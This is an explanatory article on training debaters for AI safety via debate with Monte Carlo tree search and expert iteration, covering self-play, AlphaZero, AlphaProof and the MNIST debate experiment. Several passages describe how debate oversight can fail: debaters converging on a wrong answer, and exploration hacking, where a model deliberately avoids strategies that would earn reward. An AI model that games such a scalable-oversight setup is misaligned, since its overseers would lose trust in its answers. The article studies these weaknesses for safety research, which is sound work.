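# Tree search and expert iteration in debate training

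## The debate game and the refutations that training can miss

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI models to answer questions whose answers people cannot check. Two copies of a model argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the copy the judge favors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). One way to train the debaters borrows from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. It searches ahead over possible arguments and rebuttals, then trains the model to produce what the search found without having to search. The reason to consider this approach is that the simpler way of training has a weakness, which follows from the rules of the game.

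The debate game is meant for tasks where ordinary supervision fails. People can train a model by demonstration on tasks they can do themselves, and by approval on tasks whose results they can evaluate. On harder tasks, the result may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but its objection might also be flawed and need its own rebuttal. Debate lets the models keep answering each other until they reach something a person can judge.

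### The rules

In its simplest form the game goes as follows.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The reward is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

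The judge might be told to pick the debater that said the most useful true thing. Nobody assigns the debaters a side, so neither has to defend a falsehood, and a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments. Because human time is limited, a model trained to predict human verdicts can replace the human judge in most debates. After training, the debates can stop. A user asks a question and takes the answer from step 2, so an error that the training debates never exposed reaches the user with no opponent to contest it.

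### One path through the tree

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Bob, the second, says Bali, and is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns, having no argument left that they expect to change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is no reason to stop earlier, because a judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the faster service.

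Many relevant points never come up in the debate, including that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and that Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on the third turn, she should have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. The full reason for the right answer is the whole *debate tree*, which contains all the ways the debate could continue and the verdict at the end of each, but the judge sees only one path through it.

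That path is evidence about the rest of the tree only if both sides play well. Suppose the passport problem were real and no faster service existed, but Alice failed to mention the problem. The transcript would look just as orderly, and the judge would pick Bali. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where one game between strong players is good evidence about which opening moves were sound, even to a spectator who can only count the final score. A game between beginners is much weaker evidence.

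The same point has a short formal version. Take a debate with one statement each, and write $H(q,x,y)=1$ if the judge sides with Alice after question $q$, Alice's statement $x$ and Bob's statement $y$. Alice has a winning statement when

$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, when some $x$ wins against every possible $y$. Longer debates add further alternations of "some" and "every". But a debate that actually takes place contains only one $y$. The judge has to trust that Bob picked the most damaging one.

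### Lying, refuting and optimal play

The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. If it holds, they hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game, and that training can get close to such an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium here is a pair of strategies in which neither debater could do better by changing only its own.

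A *refutation* here is a move, or a line of moves, that exposes a false claim to the judge. The central claim compares the best available lie with the best available refutation. It therefore concerns optimal play, in which each side makes the strongest possible move, and doesn't guarantee that a particular model will find the refutation. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, said in an interview with Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP that a win is evidence for the winner's answer only if the opponent was raising all the relevant criticisms. On her account, a single transcript need not be convincing by itself, but it convinces a judge who also assumes that the unchallenged claims were sound.

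*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) treats debate as a formal game in which the first player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and the second player's is one minus that probability. If the statement under debate is true and a suitable debate protocol exists for that kind of question, the first player has a strategy that needs only a bounded amount of computation and guarantees at least a fixed chance of winning, whatever the opponent does. The paper uses this result to justify training by self-play. The result is a good reason to want the equilibrium, but it does not imply that a learner can find the winning strategy. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to this line of work in general in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*.

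### Self-play

In self-play, one model argues both sides, as Alice and as Bob, over many debates. After each debate, training updates the model's *policy*, its probability distribution over the next move given the debate so far, to make the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's less likely. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind this way. As Alice, the model solved a mathematics problem; as Bob, it criticised the solution. A weaker, fixed model then voted eight times on who had won. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25.

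Irving and colleagues saw two advantages in having one model play both sides. Its opponent improves as it does, so the difficulty rises with the model's skill. The two sides are also about equally strong because they use the same weights, which matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. But sharing weights also has a drawback. If the model hardly ever thinks of an objection, Alice is unprepared for it, but Bob is also unlikely to raise it.

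Nobody has proved that self-play must end in optimal play, and Irving and colleagues said they knew of no theory that explains why it should. They described one way it could fail. Both debaters become honest and, with no lies to practise on, forget how to point them out. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving likewise wrote that nothing guarantees optimal play or correct statements. Their confidence in self-play came from how well it had worked in practice in Go and other games.

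### When neither side plays the refutation

A model trained this way learns only from moves that a debater makes. If neither copy of the model ever produces the refutation of a false claim, the debater who made the claim wins, and training on that verdict makes the model more likely to repeat it.

In an invented example, two debaters argue about whether speed cameras reduced accidents on a certain road, using a long report that the judge has not read. Alice says they did, because accidents fell from 40 to 25 in the year after the cameras went up. But according to the report, roadworks closed the road for four months of that year, which by itself would bring 40 accidents down to about 27. If Bob pointed this out, Alice would reply, falsely, that the figures already allow for the closure, and Bob would then need to cite a footnote stating that they are raw counts. Suppose that, under his policy,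 Bob mentions the closure in one debate in 100 and cites the footnote in one in 100 of those. The full refutation then appears once in 10,000 debates on average, so there is about a 95% chance that it never appears in 500 training debates on this question.

Bob's vaguer complaints (small sample, unusual weather) might persuade the judge in one debate out of 20, while mentioning the closure without the footnote loses. On average, then, the first half of the only real refutation earns less reward than the vague complaints do, and training makes it even rarer. It would be easier for Bob to agree with Alice that the cameras worked, which the rules allow, and he could expect to win about half the time by doing so. Both copies of the model would then be giving the wrong answer, but their rewards would look just like those of two well-matched debaters who had settled on the truth.

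Lechner and colleagues prove a simple version of this in a small game. A proposer answers a question whose true answer is 0 or 1 and supports the answer with one of two arguments, then a responder makes one of two replies. If the proposer uses the sound argument, the judge announces the true answer whatever the responder does. If the proposer uses the unsound one, the judge announces whichever answer the responder names. The players do not know in advance which argument is sound. The proposer picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps them while they win, and drops them after a loss. Suppose the responder always names the proposer's own answer. With probability 1/4, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument, wins, and repeats both in every round. Over $T$ rounds, the expected number of wrong answers is therefore at least $T/4$, even though the proposer's expected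 number of losses is at most 1.5. The responder could have refuted the wrong answer in any of these rounds by naming the other answer. If the responder always does so, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however long the game runs.

The example is contrived. The passive responder is optimal only under the paper's worst-case standard. In the worst case, the responder faces an irrefutable argument in every round, so all its strategies are equally good. A responder that learned from its defeats would soon try the only other reply. In natural language, there are too many possible replies to try them all, and the passive responder more realistically represents a model that tries only the objections it is used to.

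The same paper makes clear why the rewards cannot reveal the problem. Let $L_P$ and $L_R$ be the numbers of rounds that the proposer and the responder lose, and $U$ the number of rounds in which the proposer gave the true answer with an argument that no reply could beat. The number of wrong answers $M$ then satisfies

$$M \le L_P + (L_R - U).$$

The proof is short. One side loses each round, so $L_P + L_R$ is the total number of rounds, and none of the $U$ irrefutable rounds contains a wrong answer. The term in brackets is the responder's *regret*, the number of rounds it lost but could have won. This number would be very useful to a trainer, but the verdicts give only $L_R$, and working out $U$ would require already knowing which defeats were avoidable.

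Observing that training has settled down does not help much either. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a debate-trained system. One requirement is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much from any other policy. Diminishing returns from training are evidence only of a local equilibrium, where neither gains from policies close to its own. To show that the equilibrium is global, a developer would need evidence that the models are not missing high rewards from strategies they never tried, whether they missed those strategies by accident or avoided them deliberately (exploration hacking). Buhl and colleagues wrote that they did not yet know how to obtain such evidence robustly, and called this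 a major gap in their argument.

Kenton and colleagues had a related measurement problem, because a stable win rate could mean either that both sides had stopped learning or that both were improving at the same rate. To tell these apart, they set each version of Alice and Bob against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Bob seemed to stop improving after roughly the first quarter of training, and Alice after about 40%. This is a better test than the win rate, but every opponent came from the same training run, so it would also miss a refutation that no version of Bob ever plays.

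Bob may have had refutations left to find. When the researchers trained Bob separately, with the correct labels, to say whether Alice's solutions were right, it learned to do so accurately, so it was capable of developing that ability. When they instead rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly, and they suspected that the judge was hard to persuade or the feedback was noisy. The judge may therefore be partly responsible for the early plateau. Some false arguments, called obfuscated arguments, may also have flaws that neither debater could find with the computation it has, in which case training isn't missing a refutation that Bob could have found.

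Tree search is meant for cases where the policy could produce a refutation but seldom does. In the speed-camera debate, the model would write many candidate replies for Bob, look for Alice's strongest answer to each, then Bob's strongest answer to that, and so on to a verdict, before choosing a reply. This can help only if at least one candidate mentions the closure. The search can then judge that reply by the best follow-up it finds, which is the footnote, whereas ordinary self-play judges it by the follow-up Bob usually makes, which loses. AlphaZero does this for board positions with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more computation on promising moves. Expert iteration, the other half of the method, trains the policy to imitate what the search chose, so that Bob can come to routinely use an argument that first took extra computation to find. Alice's claim about the cameras would then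 start to lose, and the reward would begin to favour the true answer.

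## How the training loop works, from board games to debate

Researchers used board games to develop the loop of searching and training. Each round of training improves a neural network, which then guides the next search.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, the root. Each node is a position and each edge is a move. The full tree is far too large to examine, so the program runs a fixed number of simulations. Each simulation follows one path down from the root and adds one new position at the end. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 1,600 simulations per move to train AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came just before AlphaZero.

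AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a position $s$ and outputs a probability for each legal move (the policy) and an estimate $v$ of how the game will end (the value). The search uses both, and each of its simulations has four steps.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, follow the move with the highest score under the rule given below, and repeat from each position reached, until the path arrives at a position that is new to the tree.
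2. **Expansion.** Add the legal moves from that position to the tree, each with its probability from the network and a visit count of zero.
3. **Evaluation.** Take the network's value $v$ for the new position. Older programs instead played the game on to the end with quick moves, a *rollout*, and used the result.
4. **Backup.** Go back up the path, add one to the visit count of each move on it, and update each move's average value. What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the value switches sides at every level.

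The selection rule is a variant of one called PUCT. At position $s$, the search follows the move

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\left[\,Q(s,a)+c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\,\right].$$

Here $a$ is a candidate move and $b$ runs over all legal moves at $s$. $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have taken move $a$ from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average value those simulations returned, for the player choosing the move. $P(s,a)$ is the *prior*, the probability the network gave the move before any search. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the weight on exploration. The second term is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. The prior therefore determines where simulations go early in the search, and the values they return count for more later.

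This can make the search slow to find rare refutations. In the speed-camera debate, suppose Bob has only two candidate replies: the vague complaint, with a prior of 0.99 and a 5% chance of winning, and the road closure, with a prior of 0.01. If $c_{\text{puct}}=1$ and $Q$ starts at 0, the search first tries the road closure on its 164th simulation. Sampling replies from the policy would take 100 tries on average. AlphaGo Zero reduces such delays by mixing random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter. If the noise happened to fall equally on both replies, the prior of the road closure would rise to about 0.13, and the search would try it on the eighth simulation. But the footnote that completes the refutation comes at Bob's next turn, where no noise is added to its low prior, and the search rarely returns to a branch that keeps losing.

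When the simulations are over, the visit counts at the root $s_0$ become a new set of move probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s_0)=\frac{N(s_0,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s_0,b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the formula favours the most visited move. At $\tau=1$, each move's probability is its share of the visits, and as $\tau$ approaches 0, the most visited move gets all the probability. AlphaGo Zero used $\tau=1$ for the first 30 moves of each training game, to add variety, and a value close to 0 after that. Visits are a safer guide than $Q$ because a move with only two visits can have a high average by luck. The program uses the probabilities $\pi$ to choose its move in the game, and the policy is trained to match them.

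$Q$ is an average over everything below a move, so it differs from the value under best play by both sides. The gap shrinks as the selection rule directs more simulations to each side's best replies. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, argues that averaging also has an advantage, because the value network's errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree. Conventional chess programs compute the best-play value directly, which carries the largest error up to the root.

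### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called the full loop *expert iteration*, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. The apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, and the expert searches from each of them. Training on the results produces a new apprentice, which then guides the expert. In this loop the search discovers good moves and the network generalises them to new positions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the network for both.

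For a position $s$ the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log p(a\mid s)\;-\;\big[z\log v(s)+(1-z)\log(1-v(s))\big].$$

In the first term, which trains the policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the share of the expert's visits that went to move $a$, and $p(a\mid s)$ is the apprentice's probability for the same move. The term is smallest when the two agree. In the second term, $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and 0 otherwise, and $v(s)$ is the predicted chance of winning. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) turns search records from board games into training text for language models. It uses a more general formula, with a weight on the value term. When that weight is zero, the loop trains a policy but no value function.

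Anthony and colleagues tested the method on an 81-cell board of Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. They began with imitation alone, training a network on the moves chosen by an MCTS that ran 10,000 simulations per move with no network to guide it. After training on 400,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search without doing any search itself.

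One network was trained to predict only the move the search chose, and another to predict the share of search visits each move received. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the network trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger, give or take 13. (A 200-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.) Visit shares show when two moves were nearly as good as each other, so training penalizes the network only slightly for confusing them. They also rank the moves the expert did not play, and a later search may need that ranking. In debate, training on visit shares would keep some probability on a promising rebuttal that narrowly lost to another.

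The researchers then used the network to guide the search by adding a bonus for moves it rated highly. The guided search won 97% of its games against plain MCTS. The network made the search half as fast, but this matters little, since plain MCTS with twice the simulations won only 56% of its games against the version without the extra simulations.

In Anthony and colleagues' experiments, the full loop produced stronger networks faster than REINFORCE, a standard method that makes moves from won games more likely, when both started from the same network. The loop also improved at every iteration and varied little between runs. The paper attributes this stability to the search, which examines several possible replies to each move it recommends and so keeps plans from overfitting to the current opponent.

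The final program, again with 10,000 simulations per move, played MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009. It won 75.3% of games when MoHex had the same number of simulations and 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many. It won 55.6% when MoHex took four seconds per move, more than six times as long as the final program's search. A newer version of MoHex, about 250 Elo points stronger on a larger board, was not available for the comparison, so Anthony and colleagues claimed only that their program was competitive with the best.

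### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind developed the same loop independently and ran it with roughly 100,000 times as much training computation. DeepMind (2017) announced that AlphaGo Zero had started from completely random play, with no human games to learn from, and had beaten an earlier, champion-beating version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. The loss is nearly the same as in Hex:

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

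The result $z$ is now $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss, and a squared error replaces the logarithmic value term. The last term discourages overfitting, where $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $c$ is a small constant. AlphaGo Zero takes $z$ from games in which both sides searched before each move. Anthony and colleagues did not have enough computing power to generate enough of those games, so they took $z$ from quick games between apprentices.

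In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rated a large version of the program, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, with and without its search. With five seconds of search per move, its rating was 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055, a gap of 2,130 points, which means it would almost never win a game against the version with search. Its rating was also just below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

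The result in Hex looked better for the network, but the search it had to match there never improved. AlphaGo Zero's search uses the network being trained, so whatever the network learns also makes the search stronger. The remaining gap between the network alone and the network with search matters for debate, because users would presumably get the debater's answer without a search. If a debater depended on search as much as AlphaGo Zero does, users would get their answers from the weaker player. Irving and colleagues mention that debaters could simulate debates before answering, which would bring back some of the search but would take more computation.

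AlphaZero applied the loop to chess and shogi as well as Go, with 800 simulations per move in training and almost the same settings for all three games. AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new network only if it beat the previous best in more than 55% of 400 test games. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually. In 100-game matches, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million, so AlphaZero's strength came from choosing which lines to examine. Silver and colleagues give no rating for the AlphaZero network without search.

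A *ladder* in Go is a chain of forced moves that can run across the whole board before it becomes clear whether the stones at stake survive. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training, even though it searched before every move. A ladder resembles a refutation that needs many exchanges before the judge can see that it works, so debate training may also find such refutations late.

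### The same loop for debate

Irving and colleagues noted the connection between AlphaZero and debate. If someone doubts a move that AlphaZero recommends in Go, a second copy of the program can supply a countermove, the first can answer it, and so on to the end of the game. In this sense AlphaZero is already a debate model, with the rules of Go as its judge. Later in the paper they compare debate with amplification, a related proposal in which a person splits a hard question into subquestions for a model to answer. They write that both are computations over trees and so "can benefit from AlphaZero-style iteration", but the paper does not spell out the procedure.

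The translation is fairly direct. The state is the question together with the transcript so far. A move is an answer to the question or, later on, a speech. The opponent is the same model arguing the other side, in the real debate and in the imagined ones inside the search. The game ends after a fixed number of turns, and the judge's verdict takes the place of the score. The loop then looks like this:

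```
 1  start with a debater that has a policy p and a value function v
 2  repeat for many debates:
 3      draw a question; the transcript is empty
 4      for each turn (one answer per side, then the speeches):
 5          s = question + transcript
 6          sample candidate moves for s from p; make s the root
 7          for each of a fixed number of simulations:
 8              SELECT    follow the PUCT rule down to a new transcript
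 9              EXPAND    sample candidate moves for it from p
10              EVALUATE  estimate each side's chance of winning with v
                          (if the debate is over, use the judge's verdict)
11              BACK UP   update N and Q along the path, switching sides
12          pi = each candidate's share of the visits
13          store (s, pi); draw a move from pi and add it to the transcript
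14      z = the judge's verdict on the finished debate
15      add z to each stored state, as a win or loss for the side to move
16      train p to match pi, and v to match z
```

Lines 6 and 9 differ from the board-game version because the candidates are whatever the policy generates, whereas the rules of Go determine a complete list of legal moves. Lines 10 and 14 use a judge in place of Go's scoring rule. The remaining lines need no change in principle. The loop does not require a special kind of network, since search affects only how the debater trains. No published system appears to run all sixteen lines on natural-language debates.

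Line 4 treats answers as moves because users receive the answers, so the loop must improve how the policy chooses an answer as well as how it defends one. If the search finds that a false answer loses to a good rebuttal, the target in line 12 gives that answer less probability, even if it won earlier debates against weaker rebuttals.

A single debate with eight turns and 800 simulations per turn needs 6,400 evaluations. Without a value function, each evaluation would require playing a debate to the end and getting a verdict, nearly always from the model that stands in for the human judge.

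Letting debaters resign saves some computation. AlphaGo Zero resigned training games that it estimated to be lost, but played 10% of its games to the end to check that fewer than 5% of resignations came in games it could have won. A debate version would need a similar check, because a debater that resigns too early never makes the argument that would have won the debate.

### A choice between two rebuttals

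A small example with illustrative numbers shows what the search adds. Alice has claimed that a drug shortens hospital stays, and Bob is considering two rebuttals. Rebuttal A is that the drug's manufacturer paid for the trial. Rebuttal B is that patients who went home early returned to hospital more often. Based only on the debate up to and including the rebuttal, Bob's chance of winning is 0.70 with A and 0.55 with B. Bob's policy also assigns A the higher probability, 0.60 against 0.40 for B.

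Alice has a good reply to A: an independent agency reanalysed the data and got the same result. After that reply Bob's chance falls to 0.30. Her best reply to B, that the increase in readmissions was small, lowers his chance only to 0.50.

| | Rebuttal A | Rebuttal B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before search | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Bob's chance before a reply | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Bob's chance after the best reply | 0.30 | 0.50 |
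| Visits after 10 simulations | 5 | 5 |
| Visits after 100 simulations | 25 | 75 |
| Target for the policy ($\tau=1$) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The visit counts follow from the PUCT rule with $c_{\text{puct}}=1$, on the simplifying assumption that the first visit to a rebuttal returns the chance before any reply and every later visit returns the chance after Alice's best reply. A gets most of the simulations at first because its prior and value are both higher. As the reply about the independent agency lowers A's average, B starts to get most of them. After 100 simulations, the averages are about 0.32 for A and 0.50 for B.

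Training then moves the policy from 0.60 and 0.40 toward the target of 0.25 and 0.75. Lowering the temperature to $\tau=0.5$ would sharpen the target to 0.10 and 0.90. More search has a similar effect. With 1,000 simulations, A's share of the visits falls to about 9%.

Ordinary self-play could easily push the policy the other way. Suppose Alice finds her reply to each rebuttal in only one debate out of ten, and Bob's chances stay where they were in the other nine. Bob then wins with rebuttal A $0.9\times0.70+0.1\times0.30=0.66$ of the time and with B about 0.55, so the verdicts reward A. The search corrects this by valuing each rebuttal according to the best reply it can find for Alice.

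The search corrects the policy only if it finds the reply. If the reanalysis never appears among Alice's candidate replies, and the search finds nothing that hurts B either, A's value stays at 0.70 and B's at 0.55. After 100 simulations A has 83 visits, and the target raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.83. The search then makes the policy more confident in the worse rebuttal. This is most likely to happen with arguments that the model rarely generates.

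### What the board games supply

Board games have a limited number of legal moves, and the program knows all of them. The policy in Go covers 362 options, one for each point on the board and one for passing. AlphaZero's encoding for chess has 4,672 entries, most of them illegal in any given position, and its encoding for shogi has 11,259. With 1,600 simulations, AlphaGo Zero could in principle visit every opening move in Go four times. Because noise is added at the root, it may try any legal move there, and the program for Hex was certain to try each move at the root at least once. In debate, neither method can reach a refutation that is not among the sampled candidates.

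The loop also needs a value that a network can learn. AlphaGo Zero learned what a winning position looks like from millions of finished games. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues found that a value network would badly overfit with fewer than about 100,000 independent examples. A debate yields only one verdict, which has to serve as the label for every turn. A half-finished argument also may not predict the verdict as well as a half-finished game of Go predicts the score.

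Finally, the training loop needs a way to determine who won. AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go to work out the position after each simulated move, to recognise the end of the game and to count the score. Even in Go, the scoring methods that people use are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so DeepMind trained the program with a stricter scoring rule that gives a result in every case. The value network could be wrong about a position in the middle of a game, but the final score was always right, and training kept moving the network's estimates toward it.

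AlphaProof, a more recent DeepMind system, shows that the loop can work with moves written as text if the outcome can still be determined exactly. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained to prove theorems in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step of a proof. A move is a line of code that advances the proof. There is no complete list of possible lines, so a 3-billion-parameter network proposes some and the search adds more at important points. The network also estimates how many steps remain. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the competition's hardest problem, though it needed days of computation.

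Training also reduced how much search AlphaProof needed. The final version solved about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each. Earlier versions could not reach that rate even with vastly more simulations. As in expert iteration generally, the network had learned part of what it previously needed search to find.

AlphaProof has no opponent, but its search faces a related difficulty. When a step splits a proof into several subgoals, all of them must be proved, so the system values the position by its hardest subgoal. A debater's speech likewise has to hold up against every reply. But Lean lists all the subgoals, while the possible replies to a speech are as open-ended as the speeches themselves.

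The exact checker also made AlphaProof's training data easier to produce. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into about 80 million formal statements. A translation that changed a problem's meaning was still useful, because Lean could correctly check a proof or disproof of the new statement. A debate judge, by contrast, can be wrong about the question it is deciding, and the loop would then train the debater to repeat the arguments that produced the wrong verdict.

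## The MNIST debate game, which was played by tree search

Irving and colleagues tested debate in 2018 with debaters that chose every move by tree search and a judge that often made mistakes. Language models were then too weak to argue, so the debates were about images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge had to identify the digit from only the four or six pixels they revealed.

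The hidden image represents whatever a judge might not know. Debate is supposed to work for models that reason better than their judges, but few such models existed in 2018, so the experiment gave the debaters an advantage in information rather than skill.

### The judge and the rules

The judge was a small neural network image classifier. Irving and colleagues trained it in advance on digits with only a few pixels showing, picked at random from the nonzero pixels (those with some ink). Its accuracy was 59.4% with six random pixels, and a second judge, trained on four pixels, reached 48.2%. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

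They then kept the judge fixed. Training it alongside the debaters would have required the correct labels during the debates, and debate is meant to work without them.

A game went as follows.

1. One player was honest and argued for the true digit. The other was a liar and announced a false one.
2. The players took turns revealing one nonzero pixel each, until four or six were showing.
3. The judge gave each digit a score based on those pixels, and the player whose digit scored higher won. The scores of the other eight digits did not count.

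In the full debate proposal, debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues assigned the honest and lying roles in the MNIST game because this made the result easy to interpret. If the honest player beats every possible lie, the truth is the best choice for a debater who can choose freely, and training that reaches optimal play should produce honest debaters.

In an example from OpenAI's announcement of the work, the image is a 5 and Alice claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which would fit a 6. Bob replies with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink. Irving and colleagues report that the judge chooses 5.

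### The search

Each player chose its pixels with MCTS, using 10,000 rollouts per move. Each rollout continued until all the pixels were showing, and the judge then scored the result, so the search didn't need a value function to estimate who was ahead partway through. It also had no trained policy and gave every nonzero pixel the same prior probability. After the rollouts, the player revealed the pixel with the most visits.

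The search used a form of the PUCT rule with $c_{\text{puct}}=1$ to choose which pixel to explore. The formula in the paper contains only the exploration term. A search that followed it literally would always pick the least visited pixel, so the visit counts would end up almost equal and the judge's verdicts would have no effect on play. Irving and colleagues cite the rule from AlphaGo Zero, so the printed formula is probably incomplete.

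The tree is small compared with that of Go, but much too large to search completely. An MNIST digit has about 150 nonzero pixels on average, according to *Sparse arrays of signatures for online character recognition* (2013). For a digit of that size, the number of six-pixel games is

$$150\times149\times148\times147\times146\times145\approx 10^{13}.$$

The judge ignores the order of the pixels, which leaves about 14 billion sets in a six-pixel game. The 60,000 rollouts used in that game could cover at most four in every million of them. A four-pixel game has about 490 million sequences and 20 million sets, and its 40,000 rollouts could cover at most 0.2% of the sets.

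The search was much more thorough near the end of a game. On the last turn of a six-pixel game, only about 145 pixels remain, and 10,000 rollouts are more than enough to try them all. One turn earlier, there are about 21,000 ways to finish the game. On the first turn, an even split would give each pixel about 67 rollouts, while each has nearly 70 billion possible continuations. So the last move was probably close to perfect, while the opening moves were rough estimates.

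### What commitment changed

Irving and colleagues also played a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit. The judge then picked the highest-scoring of the ten digits, and the liar won if that digit was wrong. The percentages below are the judge's accuracy on random pixels and the share of games the honest player won.

| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
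| Uncommitted liar, honest player first | 51.0% | 67.4% |
| Uncommitted liar, honest player second | 68.4% | 81.5% |
| Uncommitted liar, average | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Committed liar, honest player first | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| Committed liar, honest player second | 86.7% | 90.4% |
| Committed liar, average | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit helped the honest player more than two extra pixels did. Commitment doesn't change the number of possible pixel sequences, but it reduces the number of lies the honest player has to guard against at once. If Alice, the liar, has committed to 6, Bob, the honest player, only needs pixels that a 6 would lack. If she hasn't committed, his pixels in the top right corner may rule out a 6 but help her make the digit look like a 9.

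In symbols, let $\sigma$ be the honest player's strategy for choosing pixels, $\tau$ the liar's, and $\ell$ a false digit. Against an uncommitted liar, the honest player can be sure of winning if

$$\exists\sigma\;\forall\tau\;\forall\ell:\ \text{the true digit outscores } \ell.$$

Against a committed liar the condition is

$$\forall\ell\;\exists\sigma\;\forall\tau:\ \text{the true digit outscores } \ell.$$

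In the first case, the honest player needs one strategy that beats all nine lies. In the second, the player hears the lie first and can use a different strategy for each one. Irving and colleagues connect this to their argument that short debates can settle large questions, since stating the claim in advance reduces the arguments the debate has to cover.

The paper's headline result, a rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, partly reflects an easier task for the judge, which compares two digits instead of ten. The uncommitted game is a fairer comparison because the judge still has to choose among ten digits from a single set of pixels. In that game, the improvement was 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. When the honest player moved first in the four-pixel version, it won 51.0% of games, barely above the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

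The honest player gained 14 to 17 points by moving second against an uncommitted liar and about 3 against a committed one. Irving and colleagues explain the advantage this way: if the first player had a winning strategy, the second could copy it by ignoring the opponent's latest pixel each time. The limited search may have increased the advantage, because the second player makes the last move, which is the easiest to search.

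### Nine lies and three seeds

A liar that must commit to a false digit can still choose which one, so Irving and colleagues played nine games on each image, one for each false digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if the liar won any of them.

Counting the best of the nine lies favours the liar when the search is noisy. MCTS broke ties at random and examined only a tiny part of the tree, so a lie that should lose would sometimes win because the honest player missed a good pixel. If each of the nine lies should lose but wins 3% of the time by luck, the chance that at least one wins is $1-0.97^9$, or about 24%. The same problem affects any search that keeps the best of many noisy scores.

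Irving and colleagues reduced the noise by playing three games for each lie, with different random seeds, and averaging the results before picking the liar's best result. In the invented example, if the averages are of wins and losses, this raises the honest player's expected score from 76% to about 81%. The score would be 100% without noise, so three games remove only part of the bias.

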